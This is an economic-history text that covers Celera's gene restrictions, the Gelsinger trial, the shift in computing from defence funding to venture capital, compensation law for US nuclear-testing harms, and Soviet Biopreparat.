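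By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, against 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and laboratories had used 3% of the Celera genes in a diagnostic test, against 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had first sequenced genes with known medical value. Williams therefore compared the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003, which had looked equally promising. Across these comparisons, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%. Years later, scientists still knew less about the genes released in 2003 than about those released in 2002.

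Williams did not judge whether the public gained or lost from Celera's entry. The restrictions affected 6% of genes for up to two years, whereas any gain in speed applied to the whole genome. If Celera brought the sequence forward by even a year, the benefit could easily exceed the loss, though the same speed without the restrictions would have been better.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died on 17 September 1999 in an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the law scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson's *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009), he was the first person reported to die in a human gene-therapy trial. He had a rare liver disease that disrupts how the body handles ammonia, and the trial tested whether a modified virus could safely carry a working gene into the liver.

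The trial was funded by federal grants and by Genovo, a company that owned rights to market the discoveries of James Wilson, the director of the university's gene-therapy institute. By 1999 Genovo was giving the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson was one of Genovo's founders, and he and his family held a 30% non-voting stake in it. The university held 3.2%. A university committee had reviewed the arrangement in the mid-1990s, raised concerns and let it stand. A newspaper later valued Wilson's shares at $13.5 million, though he says he made much less.

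It is uncertain whether this money hurried the trial. According to the Science History Institute, Wilson denied that it affected the study and said nobody could have predicted Gelsinger's reaction. In WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*, the bioethicist Art Caplan recalled critics' arguments that the researchers had moved too fast and that the consent form did not mention warning signs from animal experiments. An investor would have had reason to want the trial to continue, but so would a scientist who wanted to be first. The case shows a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the conflict caused the death, because there is no similar trial whose leaders held no shares to compare it with.

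The Food and Drug Administration suspended human research at the institute in January 2000, and the university eventually closed the programme. Gelsinger's family sued that September and settled within weeks for an undisclosed sum, according to the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gelsinger Family and University Settle*. Federal prosecutors then brought civil fraud claims over alleged false statements about the study. In 2005 the university agreed to pay $517,496 and a partner hospital $514,622, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The two payments together equalled about a quarter of what Genovo had given the institute in a single year. The agreement also restricted the clinical research of Wilson and two colleagues for several years, as *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death* (2005) reported.

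Suspension and lost careers probably hurt the institute and its researchers more than the federal settlement did. In April 2000, according to CBS News, the American Society of Gene Therapy adopted new guidelines that barred investigators who choose patients, obtain their consent or manage their care from holding shares in a company that sponsors the trial.

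## Spending records of computing's move from defence contracts to venture capital

Computing moved from state to private funding, whereas investors paid for the railways from the start and the state paid for the atomic bomb. In the 1950s the American government paid for most computing. By the late 1970s the armed forces were a minor customer of an industry that included investor-backed companies such as Intel. Good spending records survive for those years, so researchers can follow the same technology under both kinds of funding. But the technology was also maturing, and some of the changes would have happened under any funder.

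### Computers for air defence

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the country's first electronic digital computer, which was running by late 1945. Over the next fifteen years the government provided about three-quarters of the field's funding, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. The sums were small at first, $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950.

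Whirlwind, a computer built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began in 1944 as part of a Navy flight simulator. Its leader, Jay Forrester, planned to spend $875,000 over two years. He then decided to build a general-purpose machine fast enough to respond to events as they happened, and by 1947 his estimate had reached almost $3 million. By 1949 Whirlwind took up nearly 65% of the mathematics budget of the Navy's research office, which planned to cut Whirlwind's funding in 1951 from $1.15 million a year to $250,000. The Air Force rescued the project because it wanted the machine for air defence. In all, the Navy spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million. Whirlwind therefore had a soft budget constraint, although a second agency rescued it rather than the original funder.

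The Air Force used Whirlwind's design for SAGE, a network of radars and computers for tracking Soviet bombers. The Air Force opened 23 SAGE centres between 1958 and 1963 at an estimated cost of $8 billion to $12 billion, at least four times the cost of the atomic bomb, not adjusted for inflation. By then the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE could not stop, but the centres ran into the 1980s.

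SAGE did more for the computer industry than for air defence. IBM built 56 computers for it and earned over $500 million. The software contractor had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963. Its policy was not to match higher salaries offered by other firms, so 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. MIT earned $25 million in royalties from a new kind of memory developed for Whirlwind, more than the two services had spent on the whole machine. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still paid for about 35% in 1963.

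### Chips for missiles and the Moon

Private firms made the main inventions in electronic components. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 with its own money. During the 1950s each armed service funded its own method of shrinking electronics, and the Army spent $26 million on its method. The integrated circuit, or chip, which puts a complete circuit on one piece of semiconductor, did not fit any of these programmes. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government funding, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture it.

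Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) argue in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* that the government was a much better customer than sponsor of research. In 1959 AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight makers of vacuum tubes, the older technology, received 78% of the government's research money for semiconductors, though they made only 37% of sales. Newer firms received the other 22% but made 69% of military sales, because the armed services bought from whoever could deliver. From 1955 to 1961 the government spent about $842 million on semiconductors, compared with about $66 million directly on semiconductor research and production lines.

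Commercial buyers distrusted the first chips. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided against using them in the System/360 computers it announced in 1964. But in 1962 NASA chose chips for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract in the autumn of 1962 to design 13 custom circuits for the missile, according to the Computer History Museum, and by 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of chips.

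The yearly figures come from *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the industry. The paper draws heavily on the work of the economist Richard Levin. The figures for government purchases from 1962 to 1964 are estimates, and the figures for other buyers are total sales minus government purchases.

| Year | Chips bought by the government ($ million) | Chips bought by others ($ million) | Government share |
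|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government's share fell even though its purchases rose almost thirtyfold, because other buyers' purchases grew faster. Its share of all semiconductors, including single transistors, had already peaked at 48% in 1960. It was 28% in 1964, 13% in 1971 and 6% in 1973, before rising to 12% in 1977.

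Prices fell quickly over the same years. EEJournal reports that the MIT laboratory designing the Apollo computer paid Fairchild $43.50 each for 100 simple chips in February 1962 and $29.10 each for 200 more in April. Texas Instruments was charging $1,000 each for hand-built chips and had not yet delivered them. By November 1965, a Fairchild chip with two comparable circuits cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), though it was probably a lower-grade part.

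Transistor sales help to show what early orders contributed. Manufacturers of a new component usually cut costs as they gain experience, and a simple way to describe this is

$$P = P_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

where $P$ is the price, $Q$ is yearly output and the subscript 0 marks the starting year. From 1957 to 1965 the average price of a silicon transistor fell from $17.81 to $0.86 while output rose from 1.0 million to 274.5 million, so $b$ was about 0.54 and each doubling of output went with a price cut of about 31%. Germanium transistors, which consumer goods such as portable radios mostly used, fell from $1.85 to $0.50 as output rose from 27.7 million to 333.6 million. That also works out at about 31% per doubling.

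The armed forces preferred silicon transistors because they worked over a wider range of temperatures, but military orders do not seem to have made their price fall faster with each doubling of output. The orders paid for the first few doublings, when a silicon transistor cost roughly ten times as much as a germanium one and had few civilian customers. This estimate is rough because lower prices also raise sales, and because Fairchild's new manufacturing process worked for silicon but not for germanium. Langlois and Steinmueller think that without military revenue American firms would have developed at about the same pace as European and Japanese firms, which stayed with germanium longer.

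### A guaranteed order and a staged investment

Military buyers paid extra for performance. Levin found that in the mid-to-late 1950s they paid about twice the civilian price for semiconductor devices, and another estimate is four times the civilian price for transistors. They also reduced the supplier's risk by paying as work progressed and ordering in volume. A venture investor has no use for the product and makes money only if the company grows enough for someone to buy its shares for much more than the fund paid.

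Suppose a prototype costs 2 and the factory another 10, and there is one chance in five that civilian customers will want the product, in which case their business is worth 50. An investor who had to commit the full 12 at the start would lose 2 on average, since $0.2 \times 50 - 12 = -2$. If he can show the prototype to customers first and build the factory only if they want it, he gains 6 on average, since $0.2 \times (50-10) - 2 = 6$. Writing $p$ for the chance of success and $K$ for the cost of the factory, the gain from being able to stop is

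$$(1-p)K = 0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

which is the money he does not spend on factories for products that nobody wants.

If the Air Force promises to pay 15 for the factory's output, whatever civilians buy, the company covers its costs without any civilian sales. It therefore builds the factory every time instead of one time in five. But the state pays the 15 even if its needs change, as they did with SAGE.

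Staged investment works only if a cheap early test can reveal whether a market exists. No such test was available for chips in 1962, because most civilian buyers would want them only after the price had fallen by more than 90%, and that would happen only after someone had bought a great many. A fund that stopped at the first discouraging result would probably have abandoned chips at that point.

### Fairchild, Intel and the pension rule

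AT&T licensed its transistor patents widely and invited other firms to visit and learn the methods. A vice president explained that if the invention was as big as the company thought, it could not make all the technical contributions itself. This let small companies enter the industry. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left Bell to start a firm in California, and eight of his staff quit in 1957. Arthur Rock, a young New York investment banker, approached dozens of companies for them before Fairchild Camera and Instrument agreed to put up about $1.4 million in return for an option to buy the new business. Fairchild Semiconductor's first order came from IBM, which needed transistors for a bomber's navigation computer.

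Digital Equipment Corporation also began in 1957, when American Research and Development, an early venture capital firm, paid $70,000 for 70% of the company. The stake was worth more than $300 million by the end of the 1960s. Digital's founder, Kenneth Olsen, had worked on Whirlwind and said that his company was based entirely on Whirlwind's technology. The investors therefore benefited from work on a machine that had cost the Navy and Air Force $17.4 million.

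Rock helped Noyce and Gordon Moore raise $2.5 million in 1968 to leave Fairchild and found Intel. A Japanese calculator company, Busicom, then asked Intel for a set of custom chips, and an Intel engineer proposed a single programmable one instead. This was the first microprocessor, which Intel sold in small quantities for $300 to $400. In *The Microcomputer*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, Kleiman (1975) found that the armed forces had not paid for the research or bought the first units, and that Intel's plans had not included them. He credited venture capital for much of this, because it paid for new companies to try what larger ones neglected.

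The armed forces had still helped indirectly. In the late 1960s their research funds and purchases supported the manufacturing technology that Intel used. They also required at least two suppliers for any important component, which encouraged companies to license or copy one another's designs. By 1975 commercial makers were using the same practice to win customers for microprocessors.

Venture money became scarce in the mid-1970s. A statement at a U.S. Senate hearing held in 1977 or 1978 described an "astonishing drop" in the creation of small high-technology companies. Federal research spending, adjusted for inflation, had also fallen by more than 16% in a decade. Pension funds had plenty of money, but a 1974 law required their managers to invest prudently, and many took this to rule out any single risky holding. In 1979 the Labor Department announced that a risky investment could be prudent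 as part of a diversified portfolio. New commitments to venture funds rose from $424 million in 1978 to more than $4 billion in 1986, and the pension funds' share rose from 15% to more than half. The pension rule was not the only cause, since Congress had also cut the tax on capital gains in 1978.

Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner (2000) used the 1979 rule change to test whether venture capital leads to more inventions or merely goes where inventions are already coming. The change suits this test because it increased the supply of venture money for reasons unrelated to any industry's prospects. Kortum and Lerner followed patents in twenty American industries over three decades. Venture capital amounted to less than 3% of companies' own research spending between 1983 and 1992, but they estimated that it may have accounted for about 8% of industrial innovations. A dollar of it was therefore associated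 with nearly three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a start-up may patent an idea that a large company would keep secret. The comparison is also only with corporate research, so it does not show how investors compare with the state.

### Secrecy and military control

Bell Laboratories feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor, so it told them about the invention only a week before the public announcement. It could wait that long because it had not used government money. If the state had paid for the work, AT&T might have had no right to license the transistor, and Fairchild and Texas Instruments might have had no transistor to improve.

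The Pentagon tried to regain its influence over chip design in 1979 with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme, whose cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. To keep the results from the Soviet Union, the Pentagon limited exports, publication and commercial use. Intel refused to take part, partly because of these rules, and developed its own advanced chips for a larger market. Participating companies had spent about $300 million of their own and wanted to sell the results to civilians while keeping them from rivals. The Pentagon wanted every defence contractor to share the technology and opposed civilian sales that might help an enemy. IBM avoided sharing by mixing the new designs with proprietary technology that the government could not make it disclose.

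By 1988 only one aircraft, a version of the F-111, was receiving new parts based on VHSIC chips. Slomovic reports that contractors blamed managers of weapons programmes, who no longer wanted to risk an untried component. In 1962 their predecessors had put untried chips into a nuclear missile. By the 1980s the Pentagon could buy proven commercial chips that were cheaper, which may partly explain the difference. The Defense Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992) reported that VHSIC had absorbed almost all of the Pentagon's research money for silicon in the 1980s, and that most of that funding ended with the programme.

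The armed forces thus lost much of their power to decide what companies built, and relied more on controlling where companies could sell it. Kleiman had predicted this in 1975, warning that the Soviet Union would ask for American microprocessors and that some firms would be willing to supply them. As a large buyer, the Air Force could write its requirements into a contract, whereas an export ban stops a sale without changing the design.

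Knowledge spread quickly under both kinds of funding, but by different routes. In the 1950s it spread through government orders placed with several firms and through staff trained on SAGE. In the 1970s it spread through managers who changed employers, mainly for financial gain. Kleiman concluded from his interviews that these moves had helped several of the major microprocessor makers compete. Investors helped spread knowledge by financing people who left established firms, although they had no general interest in openness.

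### Investors after the state

By the late 1960s, ordinary customers had replaced the government as the semiconductor industry's main source of revenue, about a decade before pension funds put large sums into venture capital. In 1963 military buyers took 47% of American transistors by value, industrial buyers 37% and consumers 16%, and computer makers alone bought as much as the whole consumer market. Government purchases of semiconductors rose from $258 million in 1960 to $536 million in 1977, roughly in line with inflation, while the whole market grew more than eightfold.

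The state also kept paying for research with no early commercial return. The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and the agency opened a computing office in 1962. With $15 million in 1965, it was by far the largest federal sponsor of such work, and it funded early research on graphics and networks.

Evidence from outside the chip industry also suggests that investors built on public spending. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces every invention funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the American government's wartime research outside the atomic bomb project's main phase. Gross and Sampat found that the money set off clusters of technology companies around the country, with more new firms and more jobs in advanced industries, and that these effects lasted until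 at least the 1970s. It also permanently shifted American invention towards the fields the office had supported. In an American Economic Association interview, the two economists give the example of Route 128 near Boston, the country's first high-technology cluster. The office presumably favored places that already had strong laboratories, so the exact size of the effect is hard to know. The long duration is stronger evidence, since most of the money stopped in 1945 and private activity kept growing where it had been spent.

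Sabrina Howell and colleagues (2021) studied how defence funding and venture capital worked together in an Air Force programme for small companies. The Air Force specified what it wanted in its conventional competitions, and in 2018 it added open ones, in which companies proposed their own ideas. The researchers compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, to patent and to sell to the armed forces outside the programme. Winning a conventional one had none of these effects, but it made the company more likely to win another award from the same programme.

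None of this proves that the chip industry needed the state. Slomovic thought it might have appeared without government money, perhaps a few years later, because telephone exchanges and large computers would eventually have required something like chips. Even on that view, government purchases brought the industry forward by several years, though the taxpayers who funded them received better missiles rather than shares in Intel.

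## Court rulings and health studies on harm from US nuclear weapons work

The Cold War budgets that paid for early computers also paid for about a hundred open-air nuclear explosions in Nevada and for the plants that made plutonium. Fallout and plant emissions reached people who had no part in the work. Their compensation claims show how a state answers for harm it has caused, and a few cases against private companies allow a rough comparison.

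### Suing the United States

Before 1946, sovereign immunity meant that someone hit by an army truck usually had to ask Congress for a private law awarding compensation. Members introduced roughly 2,000 such bills in a typical Congress and passed between a tenth and a third of them. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 let people sue instead. It makes the government liable for its employees' negligence as a private person would be, but it excludes any claim based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion.

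In April 1947, two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City, Texas, killing more than 560 people and injuring about 3,000. Government-owned plants had made the fertiliser to government specifications. About 300 claims worth $200 million depended on one test case, *Dalehite v. United States*. The trial judge found that officials had negligently let workers pack the fertiliser hot, in paper bags, with no warning that it could explode. In 1953, the Supreme Court rejected the claims by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the bags, labels and packing temperature all came from an official plan, and that cooler packing would have raised costs or cut output. It considered weighing these effects a policy judgment, so the exception for such judgments covered both the planners and the staff who followed the plan.

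The majority also held that the Act covers only negligence, so the federal government is not strictly liable for abnormally dangerous work, though a private firm may be. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, argued that a private manufacturer bears the risk when it balances cost against safety, and that the government had been acting as a manufacturer. He wrote that the majority's reading changed the old doctrine that the King can do no wrong to "The King can do only little wrongs." Congress approved compensation in 1955 and eventually paid about $17 million.

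The *Dalehite* ruling determined the outcome of the Nevada claims three decades later. Nearly 1,200 people sued the government over about 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on fallout from the tests of 1951 to 1962. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as test cases. In 1984 he found the government liable in nine, mostly cases of leukaemia, and awarded about $2.7 million. He rejected fourteen and left one open. He found that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had given radiation badges to only some residents and had decided not to test milk samples, to avoid alarming the public.

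In *Allen v. United States* (1987), three Tenth Circuit judges reversed all nine judgments. Jenkins had distinguished high-level policy from its execution by junior staff, but soon after his ruling the Supreme Court decided, in a case about aircraft inspection, that the nature of a decision matters, not the official's rank. Nobody could name a step required by the Commission's safety plans that its staff had skipped. The appeal judges wrote that the government could probably have made better plans, but that this was not enough for liability. They also thought it wrong for courts to second-guess a President who had approved each series of tests in the name of national security.

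One of the three judges agreed only reluctantly. He wrote that the Act had become largely a false promise except in "fender benders" and perhaps some medical cases, and that cancer victims had borne alone the cost of a programme meant to benefit everyone. Arrow and Lind's case for ignoring risk in public projects assumed that the state would compensate the losers, but in Nevada it had not. The rule also discourages agencies from writing precise safety procedures, because an agency that breaks its own procedure can lose in court, while one that leaves safety to its officers' judgment is much harder to sue.

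Uranium miners lost on the same ground, although their medical evidence was far stronger. They argued that federal agencies had set no safety standards for the mines and had not warned them of known dangers, but the discretionary exception barred their claims, according to ELR's *Begay v. United States* (1985). Federal researchers followed 757 Navajo miners and found that they died of lung cancer at 3.3 times the expected rate.

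### Soldiers and contractors

Soldiers could not sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act either. *Feres v. United States* (1950) decided three cases together, including one in which an army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel inside a patient. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Robert Jackson, ruled that nobody can sue the government for injuries "incident to service". The justices thought Congress had not meant to disturb the military's own compensation system, which would pay one widow more than $22,000 when state law would have allowed her at most $15,000. In testimony to Congress, the law teacher Figley (2019) defended the decision as a good-faith reading of what Congress intended. But no court examines a commander's decisions when the military awards a pension. The Court later barred personal suits against officers too, and in 1987 it applied that rule to a secret army experiment with LSD.

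Some veterans and workers from the tests therefore sued the private contractors who had helped to run them. In 1984 Congress made the United States the only defendant in any suit over a contractor's part in weapons testing, even for past acts. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987), the plaintiffs argued that the law had taken their property by taking away their right to sue. The court held that nobody has a vested right in such a claim before final judgment, and dismissed the cases under the exceptions that protect the government. Because the government already reimbursed these contractors for any damages, the law saved the Treasury more than it saved the companies.

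Other contractors have less protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court barred a Marine pilot's family from suing a helicopter maker over an escape hatch whose design the military had approved. Fritze (2026), in *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor*, reports that in April 2026 the Court refused to extend this protection to a contractor that had allegedly broken the Army's instructions. The Army had required the contractor, Fluor, to hire Afghans, but the injured soldier argued that it had not required Fluor to leave one unsupervised for long enough to build a bomb. A contractor that claims to have followed orders also cannot appeal immediately if a trial judge disagrees. Manfredi (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, explains that the justices treat the claim as a defence to liability and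 not as immunity from suit, so the contractor must first go through the trial.

### How many people fell ill

Most of the health evidence concerns iodine-131, a radioactive substance with a half-life of eight days. It settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it. Children are most at risk because they drink more milk and have smaller thyroids. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the Nevada tests had given Americans an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads, with young children receiving three to seven times as much. Four of the five counties with the highest average doses were in Idaho, hundreds of miles north of the test site.

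The institute first calculated from these doses that fallout would cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed. A refined estimate was about 49,000, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because researchers had to reconstruct weather, grazing and milk-drinking from four decades earlier, and took the risk per unit of dose mainly from studies of children exposed to X-rays. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, so the number of deaths would be far smaller. Expert reviewers found the total plausible but warned that no one could determine a particular person's dose from the county averages.

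Studies that count patients are smaller, and their findings are less dramatic. In 1993 University of Utah researchers reported 19 thyroid tumours, benign and malignant, among 2,473 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests. They attributed between 1 and 12 of the tumours to fallout.

Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, exposed its neighbours to radioactive iodine. In December 1949 the Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air, so Hanford's operators dissolved reactor fuel after letting it cool for about 16 days instead of roughly three months. The shorter cooling time left much more of the fuel's iodine radioactive. The test, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, some 500 times as much as the Three Mile Island accident.

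The Green Run accounted for only about 1% of what Hanford released. Routine operations released more than 700,000 curies between 1944 and 1957, mostly in the first three years, when managers shortened the cooling time to deliver plutonium sooner. The Green Run is notorious because it was deliberate and secret, but rushed routine production exposed people to far more radiation.

Researchers examined 3,440 people born near Hanford between 1940 and 1946 and found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated radiation doses. National Academies reviewers warned that an early version of the study overstated how firmly it ruled out harm. The dose estimates relied partly on families' memories of how much milk a child drank some fifty years earlier, and errors in those memories can hide a real effect.

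Uncertainty of this sort is fatal in court, where a victim must normally show that the defendant more likely than not caused the illness. If fallout multiplies the rate of a cancer by $R$, the chance that it caused a given patient's cancer is roughly

$$P = \frac{R-1}{R}$$

which passes one half only when $R$ is above 2. Suppose a population would have had 1,000 cancers anyway and fallout adds 200. Then $R$ is 1.2, each of the 1,200 patients has a one-in-six chance of being a victim, and none can win, although 200 of them are. The builder pays nothing for harm that certainly happened. Removing immunity would not solve this problem. Navajo miners, with $R$ at about 3.3, could have met the standard easily, and for them immunity was the real obstacle.

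### Payment without a trial

The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of 1990 did not require claimants to prove what had caused their illness. People who had lived in listed counties during the tests and developed a listed cancer received $50,000, test participants $75,000 and uranium miners $100,000. To compensate those whom radiation harmed, the act also pays many people whose illness had other causes. In the example above, paying all 1,200 patients $100,000 each would cost $120 million, or $600,000 for each cancer that fallout caused.

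Congress defined eligibility narrowly, excluding Idaho and the people who lived downwind of the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico. The Act had paid about $2.6 billion when it lapsed in 2024. In 2025 Congress revived and widened it, adding all of Idaho and New Mexico and people exposed to waste from the Manhattan Project. Fox 13's *More Utahns now eligible for downwinder cancer compensation* reports that payments to people downwind doubled to $100,000. This is still worth less than the original $50,000 was in 1990, which would be roughly $125,000 at today's prices.

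The Justice Department (2026), which runs the scheme, reports that people had filed more than 67,000 claims between its revival and November 2026. The department had approved over 14,000 of them, for more than $1 billion, or about $70,000 each. WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) shows the backlog a month earlier. One retired teacher waited only 38 days for her money, according to KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026). In the same article, an advocate says Congress set aside $5 billion. Approving every claim filed so far at the $70,000 average would cost about $4.7 billion, before any claims from the scheme's final year.

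People can file claims until the end of 2027. Those who already received $50,000 cannot apply for the difference between that and the current payment, according to New Mexico Political Report's *Downwinders have a new way to apply for compensation* (2026). KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) describes people with prostate, skin and kidney cancers who still do not qualify, and a planned bill to raise payments to $150,000 and keep the program open for 15 more years. A court award would not have depended on a vote in Congress every few decades.

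A 2000 law gives weapons plant workers with radiation-related cancer or certain lung diseases $150,000 and free medical care. A second part, added in 2004, pays up to $250,000 for disability and lost wages. Government scientists estimate each cancer patient's radiation dose and the probability that it caused the disease. To favour the worker, the programme pays if the top of the uncertainty range for that probability is 50% or more. Where records are too poor to estimate a dose, the government can presume that radiation caused the cancers in a whole group of workers. The programme has paid more than $25 billion, roughly seven times as much as RECA.

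Cleaning up the land costs far more than compensating the people harmed. In recent years the Department of Energy has estimated its cleanup liability at more than $500 billion, mostly for former weapons sites, and Hanford alone may need several hundred billion. Officials chose to dump waste in the 1940s and 1950s, leaving later generations of taxpayers to fund the cleanup.

### Suing the companies

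The 1984 law on contractors covered weapons testing but not weapons factories, so people near the factories could still sue the firms that ran them. ELR's *McKay v. United States* (1983) records an early ruling that the government and two contractors could be liable under state law for radioactive contamination of land near Rocky Flats, a plant outside Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs.

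Dow Chemical ran Rocky Flats until 1975 and Rockwell after that. The FBI raided the plant in 1989, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. Thousands of nearby property owners had sued both companies in 1990. A jury found for the owners in 2006, and with interest the judgment reached $926 million, but an appeal court overturned it in 2010 because of errors in the jury instructions. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, which compensated the owners for lost property value and not for illness. Taxpayers paid the settlement because the Department of Energy had agreed to indemnify the companies.

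People who blamed Hanford for their illnesses sued its contractors, including DuPont and General Electric. The courts held the companies strictly liable because making plutonium was abnormally dangerous, and rejected the defense that they had followed the government's instructions. It was still hard for plaintiffs to prove that Hanford had caused their illnesses. In 2005 juries considered the claims of six sample plaintiffs and awarded two of them a little over $500,000 in all. The last cases settled in 2015, 25 years after the first suits, and the government again covered the contractors' costs.

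No accident at an American commercial reactor has led to liability close to the Price-Anderson cap. About 2,000 people who claimed that radiation from Three Mile Island had made them ill lost in court in 1996 because they could not show that they had received a large enough dose, so the cap did not affect their claims. The plant's owner had also sued the federal regulator for failing to warn it of possible equipment defects, and lost under the discretionary function exception.

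The worst industrial disaster was a leak of methyl isocyanate gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, which killed thousands of people within days. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the local firm that ran the plant, and state-run Indian institutions owned part of the rest. India's government passed a law making itself the victims' sole representative and sued for more than $3 billion. An American judge sent the case to India, and in 1989 the government settled for $470 million, less than Union Carbide's profit for the previous year. Indian tribunals later approved about 570,000 claims, so the settlement came to roughly $800 per claim before interest.

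The parent company could have paid much more, so Shavell's theory of injurers who cannot pay does not explain Bhopal. The victims had lost control of their case to the Indian government, which had other interests in the outcome, including its relations with foreign investors.

### Firm or state

| Case | Who ran the work | First general payment to victims | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 1947 | US government | 1955 law | about $17 million |
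| Nevada fallout, 1951–62 | US government | 1990 law | $50,000 each, later $100,000 |
| New Mexico test, 1945 | US government | 2025 law | $100,000 each |
| Rocky Flats, 1952–89 | Dow, then Rockwell, for the government | 2016 settlement | $375 million, for property |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utility | within days, for evacuation | about $71 million in all, including legal costs |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Subsidiary of Union Carbide | 1989 settlement | about $800 each |

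Victims got a hearing more easily against companies than against the government. Every company in the table had to answer in court or settle, while the government twice avoided liability under a rule that applied regardless of negligence. Victims of private accidents also received a first payment within five years, compared with eight years at Texas City and nearly three decades or more for the bomb tests.

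Having a company to sue did not always bring victims more money. Someone with cancer downwind of the Nevada tests could eventually collect over a hundred times the average Bhopal award without proving that the tests caused it, although much of that gap reflects the difference in wealth between the two countries. People living near Rocky Flats could sue the companies that ran the plant, and the US government could pay, but they still waited 26 years for a settlement. Because the government indemnified the companies, the settlement gave them little reason to be careful.

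An American with a strong case, such as a Navajo miner, would clearly have fared better against a private defendant without special protection than against the state. Someone with a weak case, such as one of thousands with a slightly raised risk of a common cancer, would have won no compensation from either under ordinary law. The state was better for these people only because it changed the rules decades later. Americans harmed by the tests could lobby for that change, whereas people living near the Soviet Union's nuclear and biological weapons plants had no independent court and no legislature they could vote out.

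## Testimony and archives on Biopreparat and Chernobyl

Evidence about what the managers of dangerous Soviet programmes knew comes from defectors, from foreign scientists who interviewed victims' families, and from party and secret-police papers that came to light as the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet citizens could not sue the state over these programmes, so there are no court files showing what managers knew. The evidence is fullest for Biopreparat, an organisation that hid a biological weapons programme, and for the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The state funded both, but one-party rule may explain what went wrong better than state funding does.

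### A weapons programme behind a civilian front

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's (2014) written testimony to the US House of Representatives, the party leadership had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. The treaty was easy to break because the Soviet Union and the United States, which had given up its own offensive programme in 1969, had removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from Britain's draft.

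The Soviet government created Biopreparat in 1974, supposedly to make medicines. Officers from the military reserve ran it, and it employed perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 people. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health had their own sites, which brought the total to between 40 and 50 sites. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the main history of the subject, puts the whole programme's staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. By 1988 Biopreparat also controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics, so its civilian front was partly genuine. Seven or eight plants stood ready to switch to weapons if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. They were meant to be able to start producing thousands of tons within a year of an order.

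*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) puts the programme's cost at billions of rubles plus foreign currency, and concludes that the research added nothing to the country's security. In 1990, after almost two decades of expansion, the stockpiled weapons were still of older types. This looks like a soft budget constraint, but secrecy probably mattered as much as the state's wealth. According to Leitenberg, a small circle of senior scientists, General Staff officers and defence-industry officials kept the programme going. Nobody outside that circle could compare the spending with the results, and the officials could not have defended an illegal programme in public.

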